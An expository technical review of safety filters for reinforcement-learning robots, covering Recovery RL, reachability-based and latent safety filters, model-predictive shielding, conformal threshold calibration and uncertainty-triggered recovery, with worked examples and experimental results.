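The recovery policy takes over when a state-action pair scores above the threshold. All such pairs form the recovery set, which is different from the recoverable set despite the similar name. Both policies and the critic keep training throughout.

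As with a shield that corrects actions, designers have to decide what the task policy should learn when the recovery policy replaces its action. Thananjeyan and colleagues relabel the step, so if the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns left, they pair the original proposal with the result of the left turn. The task policy then learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent actually took. Without relabelling, the task policy gets no information about its own proposal and may keep making it, and in tests without relabelling the agent rarely completed its task. Relabelling can also affect how careful the task policy becomes on its own.

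The six simulated tests were two navigation tasks with obstacles, a maze, a maze that the agent saw only as images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any blocks. In one of the block tasks, the gripper also had to avoid a moving arm. The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. They ran each method ten times and measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best earlier method, although the model-free version did much worse in the block tasks.

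The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red obstacles. Here the ratio was three times as high as for the next-best method, in three runs per method.

Recovery RL did much worse if the critic and recovery policy had no training before the task began. In the first block task, pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps worked almost as well as on 20,000, but performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000.

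Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. If the recovery policy was active, the gate had detected the hazard, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. If the recovery policy was inactive, the gate had missed the hazard.

| Task | Violations with recovery policy active (model-free) | Violations with recovery policy active (model-based) |
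|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the maze and the first block task, a better recovery policy or an earlier warning would have helped most. On the physical robot, the detector missed every violation, so a better recovery policy alone would have prevented none of them. That figure is rough because it comes from only three runs, but this test was the closest to real use.

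Zhang and colleagues object that Recovery RL's critic estimates the wrong risk. Its estimate depends partly on how the task policy would handle a situation, and early in training the task policy handles almost everything badly. They compare this to a beginner who drives off several narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could keep practising. They therefore argue that the critic should estimate the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy.

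They added each kind of gate and recovery policy to the same trained task policy and ran 500 test episodes per task. In one task with a simulated point robot, the recovery policy acted in 55% of steps with Recovery RL and 28% with their own method. The violation rate fell from 11.6% to zero, and the reward nearly doubled. But in another task, interventions fell from 67% to 24% of steps while violations rose from 0.4% to 3.2%. Trusting the recovery policy more makes the agent more useful, but it makes the critic's errors more likely to cause violations.

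### Reachability filters

A safety critic estimates the probability of a violation, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates how close the system will come to one. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive in safe states and negative in failure states. For collisions, it is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value function *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have, from now on, if it acts as safely as possible:

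> *V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. The formula takes a minimum because one unsafe moment is a violation, however safe the rest of the journey is. The maximum selects the best available action. For the car at 80 km/h and 40 metres from the curb, the margin is 40 metres, but *V* is only 9 metres because the car needs 31 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the curb, the margin is still positive, but *V* is −11 metres.

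A state has a positive *V* when some sequence of actions from it keeps the agent safe, and the recovery policy takes the action with the highest *V* at each step. This solves the overcautious gate's problem because the calculation considers steering as well as braking. The standard filter lets the task policy act while *V* is positive and switches to the recovery policy when *V* reaches zero. Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter because it intervenes only when the next mistake could make a violation unavoidable.

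*V* can't be calculated exactly for most robots, so designers often train a network to approximate it. Sue and colleagues learn a similar function with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. In theory, the right threshold for their function is zero. Because training only approximates that function, they raise the threshold until the filter works in practice, which makes it intervene earlier. This helps if the network slightly overestimates safety near the boundary. But if the network gives a hazard the same score as a very safe state, no threshold can separate the two.

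Some failures are also hard to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A margin for spilling is hard to write down, but people can tell from a picture whether the sweets are on the table. The researchers built a latent safety filter, which applies the reachability calculation inside a world model.

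The world model learns from recorded images and actions, including failures. One part compresses each image into a latent, and another predicts the next latent after an action. A classifier, trained on images labelled "safe" or "unsafe", supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning then approximates *V* on sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't spill more sweets during this stage of training. In a simpler test with a simulated car, these sequences started from recorded observations and lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones might have drifted too far from the data.

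The filter achieved an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect detector and both misses and false alarms lower the score. It also reduced violations by 63.6% compared with a task policy trained by imitation, though more than a third remained. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would only be safe with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that both the training and the operation of the filter rely on imagined futures, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

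### Simulating ahead before each action

Model-predictive shielding does its main safety check while the system is running. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the following procedure:

1. Simulate one step of the task policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the recovery policy for up to *N* steps.
3. If the recovery policy reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, without a violation on the way, let the task policy act. Otherwise, use the recovery policy now.

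For a running robot, the safe final state could be standing upright. The robot can run at any speed as long as the simulation shows that it could still stop without falling. It doesn't have to stop completely once the recovery policy takes over, since the task policy can resume as soon as its next action passes the test.

The safety proof is the same as for the recoverable set, and *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses it. The computer only has to check the robot's current situation, rather than every situation it might encounter, which also lets it handle a new arrangement of obstacles. If the simulation takes too long, the gate can treat the action as unsafe, because the previous check already confirmed that the recovery policy is available.

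Bastani assumes that the model of the robot is correct and contains no randomness, and that the robot knows where the obstacles are. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. Goodall and Belardinelli object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) that this extension relies on shortcuts that invalidate the guarantee.

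Another option is to simulate many random futures, but this becomes expensive when the permitted risk is small. For a risk of one in 100,000 per step and 99% confidence, the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite requires about 460,000 simulations per check. (They give the number as 46,000, which would fit a risk of one in 10,000.)

Their own method, which preceded RECREG, learns the model from experience. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The gate passes an action only if this whole range stays within the safe states and ends in a region where the recovery policy can keep the system safe. In tests at the end of training, the agents had no violations in ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates became reliable.

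In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The gate switched to the recovery policy at every step, so the robot collected all 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the simple recovery policy, which they could verify only for a small region around a balanced position. The gate studied by Miller and colleagues was overcautious in the same way, but in a less realistic setting.

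### What each design needs to get right

All these designs need an accurate risk estimate, an effective recovery policy and enough time for that policy to work, but they differ in how they obtain them.

| Design | Risk estimate | Recovery policy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Formula or simulation | Verified in advance | Edge of the recoverable set |
| Recovery RL | Safety critic trained on violations | Trained to lower the critic's score | Discount factor and threshold |
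| Reachability filter | Safety value function | Action with the highest value | Point where the value reaches zero |
| Model-predictive shielding | Simulation before each action | Designed or trained separately | Last step from which the simulated recovery succeeds |

In Recovery RL and learned reachability filters, the recovery policy chooses its actions with the same risk scores that the gate uses to decide when to switch. If these scores are wrong in some region, the gate may switch too late and the recovery policy may then steer in the wrong direction. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that their model-based version did better in the block tasks because planning several steps ahead compensated for some of the critic's errors.

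In the car example, suppose the gate is set to start braking exactly 31 metres from the curb at 80 km/h. If it overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the car hits the curb at 32 km/h. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it hits at 40 km/h. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late, it hits at 37 km/h. Setting the gate to brake 11 metres earlier would prevent the collision in each of these cases. But if the gate fails to detect the curb, the car hits it at 80 km/h, however early the gate is set to brake.

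## Which dangers can a gate not tell apart from safe situations?

A gate computes its decision from its input, so it makes the same decision whenever two situations produce the same input. Suppose a robot is about to tilt an opaque bottle over a plate, and the camera image is the same whether the bottle is empty or full of rice. If the gate lets the robot pour, it misses a hazard when the bottle is full, but if it stops the robot, it raises a false alarm when the bottle is empty. Moving the threshold can't prevent both errors, because both bottles get the same score. Deciding at random doesn't help either, since a gate that stops 70% of these pours prevents 70% of the spills but also blocks 70% of the harmless pours.

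A gate's input may include earlier observations. If one of them is an image of somebody filling the bottle, the gate can tell the two cases apart. The argument then applies only to situations with the same observation history.

### Missing sensors and lossy encoders

Two situations can produce the same input because the sensors don't register the difference or because the software discards it. Both can happen in a latent safety filter, which uses a network called an encoder to compress each observation into a latent. The encoder gives identical observations the same latent, but it may also do this for different observations. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a second encoder can keep information the first one discards, but can't add information missing from the observation.

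Better training can't make up for information the sensor doesn't capture either. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive an upper limit on the reward that any policy can achieve with a given sensor, regardless of network size or computing power. The limit depends on how much the sensor reveals about the state and how well a robot could do the task without any sensor. For example, a drone with a very poor depth sensor can get past obstacles that always leave a gap in the same place, but some collisions may be unavoidable if the gap can be anywhere.

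It can be hard to notice that an encoder has discarded information needed to detect a danger. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, simulated a cart that balances a pole and has to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. Their encoder kept the angle and angular speed of the pole but dropped the position and speed of the cart. They started one cart at rest in the centre and another 1.5 metres away, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second, with both poles at the same tilt. The outer cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, while the central one took 9 seconds and left at the opposite end. The two carts had identical latents throughout, so even a gate with a full record of latents and actions couldn't have told which cart was about to leave the track. The world model's errors gave no warning either, because the pole moves the same way wherever the cart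 is, so a model can predict these latents perfectly.

A gate can sometimes stay safe without the discarded information by keeping an extra margin. For example, if an unseen gust can push a drone sideways by at most 0.4 metres, a gate that keeps an extra 0.4 metres from every wall is still safe, though it raises more false alarms. The paper proves that a fixed margin is enough whenever the discarded quantity can reduce safety only by a limited amount, for instance because it settles down by itself. If the quantity can reduce safety without limit while the latent stays the same, no margin is enough.

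The researchers also trained 30 pairs of encoders that differed only in whether training rewarded them for keeping the cart's position in the latent. They measured safety on a scale from 1 in the centre of the track to 0 at its ends. For the median encoder, they estimated that states with practically the same latent could differ in safety by 0.80 without the extra reward and by 0.03 with it. The world model's average error was, if anything, larger for the encoders that kept the position, so a designer who checks only how well the model predicts could pick the wrong encoder.

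### A pan of wax and a bottle of rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when a real robot lacks the sensor it needs. In their first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. The task policy left the pan where it was, so the recovery policy had to lift it before the wax overheated. They trained one latent safety filter on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images, which show temperature. In 20 trials with each filter, the robot always lifted the pan in time with the infrared filter but failed to in 85% of trials with the camera-only filter.

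Besides the problem with the gate's timing, the camera-only system's recovery policy also usually left the pan on the hotplate after the gate switched on. If pixel brightness in the infrared images rises evenly with temperature, the gate switched on at about 69°C on average, which should have left enough time. (The standard deviation was about 6 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees for the gate with infrared.) The recovery policy probably failed because the camera-only world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. For one recorded sequence in which the arm raised the pan, the model still predicted overheating. Over all the recorded test sequences, it wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. Since the gate and the recovery policy use the same risk scores, missing information can make both fail.

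In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling counted as a violation. One world model used only camera images, while another also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Kim and colleagues switched the gate off, ran a task policy that they had trained to spill, and recorded the predicted spill probability just before each spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch gave a probability that low once.

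The two tasks illustrate different gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether a violation is happening now, as with the temperature of the wax. In a prediction gap, they show a violation only after it has happened. Rice on a plate is easy to see, but by then the gate can no longer prevent the violation.

An estimation gap can also lead a filter to learn actions that keep violations out of view. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that heated up inside a hot zone, where ordinary images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. With only ordinary images, the filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without any visible sign. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate out of the zone in time.

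### How much an observation reveals

To detect estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*:

> *I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before the observation is known. It is zero if the label is certain and highest if "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. Dividing *I*(*Y*; *X*) by *H*(*Y*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0% for a useless observation to 100% for one that determines the label.

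Nobody can calculate this exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use its predictions to estimate a lower bound. A low estimate can mean that the image lacks the information or that the encoder or classifier failed to extract it.

| Task and observation | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 22.1% | 87.0% | 62.6% |
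| Wax, infrared | 80.1% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 85.3% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, camera | 96.2% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 22.1% | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 96.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 87% for wax seen through an ordinary camera mostly reflects how common safe images are. If 10% of the images show overheated wax, a classifier that labels every image "safe" has an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that recognises 93% of the safe images and 32% of the overheated ones has an accuracy of 87%, although it misses about two thirds of the overheated pans. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, is 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

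The rice figures show that the measure can miss gaps in prediction. The camera removes 96% of the uncertainty because the label refers to the present, and a spill in progress is visible. To find prediction gaps, the researchers also had each world model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. The overall scores were still almost equal, with an F1 score of 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 with touch, because most sequences were easy. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

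### Training with a sensor that the robot later lacks

Fitting an infrared camera is the obvious remedy for the wax task, but Kim and colleagues tried the cheaper option of using infrared only during training. Their third world model received ordinary images but had to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image from its latent. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

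This training couldn't put temperature into the camera image, and the share of uncertainty removed was still only 15%. But the model's predictions became much better, with an F1 score of 0.943, against 0.899 for the camera-only model and 0.986 for the model that received infrared images. The most likely explanation is that the model learned that lifting a pan cools it, which a recovery policy can use without knowing the exact temperature. The gate still had no direct measurement of when to switch on. It switched on at about 67°C on average, roughly 4°C lower than the gate with infrared and at less consistent temperatures, which in real cooking would mean taking the pan off the heat too soon.

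### Setting the threshold from recorded hazards

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the same world model and changed the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to keep an error rate below a chosen level.

Suppose a designer has recorded 19 hazards that were not used in training, and the gate gives them risk scores between 0.31 and 0.97. The designer sets the threshold at the lowest score, so the gate switches on at 0.31 or above. It then misses a new hazard only if that hazard scores lower than all 19. If the new hazard is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking lowest, so the miss rate is 5%.

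With *n* recorded hazards and the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, the probability of a miss is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). Limiting this probability to 1% therefore takes at least 99 recorded hazards. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that with 9 recorded hazards, a gate that relies on this kind of ranking can keep the miss rate to 5% only by raising false alarms in at least half of all safe situations.

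The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) defines as every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example being equally likely. This is weaker than requiring all future examples to be independent of each other. Luo and colleagues explain that snippets from a single drive are related, but each one can still be exchangeable with calibration snippets from many different drives.

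The argument holds however good or bad the score is. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a warning system for a robot gripper that used a network's estimate of whether a grasp would succeed. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of the good ones. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms for 4%. When the researchers replaced the estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms for 90% to 95% of the good grasps. A random score is distributed the same way for good and bad grasps, so catching 95% of the bad ones requires stopping about 95% of all grasps.

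How well a gate can limit both misses and false alarms depends on how much the scores of safe situations and hazards overlap. If the scores don't overlap, some threshold avoids both errors. Otherwise, calibration can only adjust the balance between them.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills and a limit of 12%, which puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. The gate with touch let the robot pour when the predicted spill probability was below 24%. The camera-only gate had to stop the robot at 2% or above, because its model had assigned probabilities that low to real spills. The researchers then tested each gate on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

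| Gate | Robot poured from full bottle | Robot poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both gates came close to the 12% limit, since 14% is only 7 bottles. But the camera-only gate treated full and empty bottles almost alike. It had been overconfident before calibration, which made it block nearly all pours, including 82% of the harmless ones.

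### Contaminated fibers and the overlap theorem

Touch helped with the bottle because it supplied information that the camera did not. Even when the camera does supply the information, the encoder can discard it and cause false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian worked out how to measure this from recorded actions, each labelled by whether the recovery policy could still prevent a violation afterwards.

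The fiber of a latent is the set of all states that the encoder maps to it. A fiber is contaminated for an action if the action is safe in some of its states and hazardous in others. Any gate that uses only the latent and the proposed action receives the same input for every state on such a fiber, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Contaminated fibers rarely show up in data, because an encoder that works with continuous numbers almost never produces exactly the same latent twice. The researchers therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. They prove that a gate that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least that share of safe actions, and that one such gate refuses exactly that share.

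To accept no recorded hazard, the gate must refuse every cell that contains one. It then also refuses all the safe actions in those cells, and their share is by definition the overlap. A gate that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

Suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions and no hazards, another contains 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and a third contains 10 safe actions and 9 hazards. The overlap is 40%, because the gate has to refuse the second and third cells to catch every hazard, and they contain 40 of the 100 safe actions. If it accepts the second cell, it misses 1 of the 10 hazards but refuses only 10% of the safe actions. Catching a single hazard in a large cell can therefore require refusing many safe actions.

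The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If each cell contained a single action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap doesn't limit what a gate that uses one can do. The overlap is mainly useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

A second theorem covers new hazards. If designers set the threshold by conformal calibration with a limit of δ, the gate accepts a new hazard with a probability of at most δ. If the recovery policy also keeps the system in the recoverable set whenever it starts there, only an accepted hazard can take the system out, so the probability of leaving in one step is also at most δ. The calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, or 49 for a limit of 2%.

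### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each episode has one extra block in a random place. The encoders receive camera images along with the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. If the gate refuses an action, the ball brakes. The researchers count an action as a hazard if it leads to contact with a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball then brakes.

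The first encoder is part of the planner's world model and learned to predict what happens next, without any safety labels. For the second, the researchers also trained the world model to predict safety labels. The third is a separate encoder that learned from the safety labels and is used only for the gate. The researchers calibrated all three gates with a limit of 2%.

| Measurement | Planner's encoder | Encoder with added safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
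|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Block positions told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The last row comes from 600 pairs of scenes in which the ball and the proposed action were the same. Only the block's position differed, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The gate on the planner's encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the latent contained almost no information about it.

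The separate encoder kept information about the block even though its latent has only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the others. The information an encoder keeps seems to depend more on its training than on its capacity. Adding safety labels to the world model's training made surprisingly little difference, but the researchers trained this version only once and tested it only in this maze.

Without a gate, the planner got the ball to 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder's gate, the ball still reached 72% of those goals, while wall contacts fell to 6% of episodes and block contacts to 1%. With the other two gates, even fewer episodes ended in wall contact, but the ball reached only 39% and 32% of the goals, mostly because the gates stopped it on the way.

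A classifier can raise false alarms even when it has the right information. When the same kind of classifier was trained on the full state, including the exact position of the block, it refused 25.9% of the safe actions at the same 2% limit, compared with 16.1% for the separate encoder. The full state contains everything the classifier needs, but apparently in a form that is harder to use.

### Limits of the bound

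The bound on misses applies to all hazards combined. In the maze, the gate on the planner's encoder missed 15.3% of the hazards due to the block but stayed within its 2% limit because it caught nearly all the others. A designer who wants a limit for each kind of hazard has to calibrate for each kind separately, with enough recorded examples of each.

The limit on the miss rate also applies to an average over possible calibration sets. Tabbara and colleagues give the formula for how much the real miss rate varies between sets. With 19 calibration hazards and a limit of 5%, the real miss rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

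The bound holds only if future hazards resemble those in the calibration data, so it doesn't cover kinds of hazard that never occurred there. The gate can also change which hazards occur, because it changes what the agent does. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. According to *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, even adjusting the gate in response to the calibration requires fresh calibration or another bound.

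Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, showed this effect with a simulated drone whose planner had no information about four obstacles. It crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers used 25 crashes to calculate a region that should contain 90% of future crash states, then made the planner avoid it. The drone still crashed in 32% of flights, now mostly at the corners of obstacles, which lay outside the region. Crashes fell to 14% when the original planner kept flying until its planned path entered the region and a recovery policy then steered the drone towards earlier safe flights. This probably worked better because the drone flew as it had during calibration until the gate switched on.

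Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their switching controller has the same problem, because they collect the calibration data with an earlier version of the gate. They therefore calibrate again on complete runs of the final controller. In the maze, the calibration hazards came from random actions, while the planner proposes actions that lead towards a goal, so the 2% bound doesn't strictly cover the planner's runs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave extending the bound to those runs for future work.

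The bound in the maze applies to each hazardous proposal, not to a whole period of use. If an agent proposes 20 hazardous actions and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a 2% miss rate, it is still 33%.

Misses may also cluster. If all 20 proposals are nearly identical, the gate may miss all of them or none. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but it could matter to a company with a large fleet. In their tests with recorded traffic, miss rates varied little between random samples, which gave no sign of strong clustering.

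Some methods give a bound for a longer period. Feldman and colleagues limit the probability that a flight becomes unsafe without warning. Their proof works because each flight ends at its first unsafe state, so the gate has to recognise only one state per flight. However, a warning at that state counts as a success even if it comes too late for a recovery policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold during use and limits the long-run average error rate, which still allows many errors in a short time.

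A designer can also lower the limit for each step. The miss rate per hazard has to be about 0.26% to keep the chance of any miss in 20 independent hazards at 5%, and this requires at least 390 calibration hazards. A lower limit also increases false alarms. In the maze, lowering the limit from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% with the separate safety encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the planner's encoder.

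## What happens when a danger is unlike the training data?

Conformal calibration limits how often a gate misses hazards like the recorded ones, but a new kind of hazard can get a low risk score, which leaves the gate off. Several research groups have therefore added a second trigger, which switches the gate on when the detector has too little relevant data to assess the situation. In most published tests, this trigger prevented some of the violations that happened when the gate used the risk score alone. It also tends to add false alarms, and it fails when the detector is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

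### A car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* illustrates the problem with a simulated car that drives at a constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. A latent safety filter evaluates each action by what a world model predicts will follow. The world model learned from recordings that never show the car inside the rectangle. When the researchers had it predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car entering and then suddenly reappearing in a safe place.

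This is probably because the world model learned to produce latents like those in its training data, none of which show a car in the rectangle. The gate therefore receives a prediction of a safe future and stays off. The recovery policy learns from the same predictions, so it may even steer towards the rectangle as if to escape danger.

A novelty detector that checks only the predicted situation doesn't help much here, because the car's position after the jump looks ordinary and only the step that led there is unusual. In a related test, the researchers built two filters. One checked how common each latent was and missed 44% of the unsafe states. The other checked how common each combination of latent and action was and missed 12%.

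### Treating uncertainty as a failure

The paper's own method, UNISafe, measures epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. UNISafe uses ten networks for the car and five for its robot tasks. Each network predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action, and also gives a spread around its prediction. The predictions usually agree where there was plenty of data, but elsewhere nothing forces them to. UNISafe measures their disagreement as follows:

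> Uncertainty = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The subtraction removes randomness that more data wouldn't reduce. Suppose two networks predict positions 4 centimetres apart. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the formula yields 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each gives a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it yields only 0.02, because the two wide predictions mostly overlap. A simpler measure that compares only the average predictions gives the same result in both cases.

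The designers have no recordings of unfamiliar situations, so they calibrate the threshold on familiar runs that they kept out of training. For the car, they set the threshold so that, with a probability of at least 95%, no more than 5% of the steps in a new familiar run will exceed it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but puts no limit on misses in unfamiliar ones. The exact value matters a lot. In a test where the world model had no recordings of failures, the filter caught 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% after the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

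UNISafe then treats any step above the threshold as a failure, like a collision, and repeats the reachability calculation. The gate therefore switches on while the recovery policy can still keep the car in familiar situations, and the recovery policy learns to avoid uncertain steps as well as known failures.

The researchers also tested a car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using recordings of 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones. UNISafe reduced the share of unsafe states that the gate missed from 30% to 5%. When the car started from one of 181 difficult positions facing the obstacle, the recovery policy kept it safe in 82% of runs with UNISafe, compared with 63% without it. Across roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, the figures were 97% with UNISafe and 98% without it. The two gates were equally accurate when the recordings included 500 or more random runs, so the uncertainty check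 helped mainly when the recordings contained few examples of the danger.

### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
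|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler measure gave the lowest failure rate, but it left 28% of the tasks unfinished, and the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. A robot that never finishes pulling out the block has fewer chances to topple the stack. Of the attempts that ended in success or failure, 25% failed with the simpler measure and 22% with standard UNISafe.

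UNISafe can be overcautious too. With a different task policy trained by imitation, it reduced failures from 44% to 15% but raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 28%. The plain latent filter did worse than no filter in this test, failing in 51% of attempts. This is consistent with its recovery policy sometimes steering towards situations that look safe only in the world model.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. A tower can collapse in many more ways than anyone can record, and the training data contained only 90 failures. They replayed, with each filter in turn, 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a more cautious safety threshold. This is the strongest result in the paper, but every replayed sequence was dangerous,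 so the test doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

### Risk or too little evidence

SEVI, Shithil and Liu's system, also switches to its recovery policy when a risk estimate has little evidence behind it. Its safety critic is a single network with four outputs for each proposed action. One output is the estimated risk. The others are ν, which measures the amount of evidence behind the estimate, and α and β, which describe how noisy the examples are. The uncertainty in the estimate is β/(ν(α − 1)).

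In the USB task, the gate switches to the recovery policy if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. Suppose an action has a risk of 0.2, with β = 1 and α = 2. If ν is 10, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the action passes. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over, although the estimated risk is still 0.2.

During training, the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the amount of evidence the critic reports. This penalty applies only to recorded examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the critic will report little evidence in unfamiliar situations. The critic did so in a limited test, where its uncertainty about one kind of USB failure fell steadily as the researchers added recordings of that failure. The method is also faster than an ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot instead of 8.2.

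The SEVI experiments used two simulated tasks, plucking a block and carrying a square nut to a peg, and one real task, inserting a USB connector into a motherboard port. The main baseline combined SEVI's recovery policy with a conventional critic that estimates only risk. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Gate during training | Block plucking | Nut transport | USB insertion |
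|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Risk-only baseline | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

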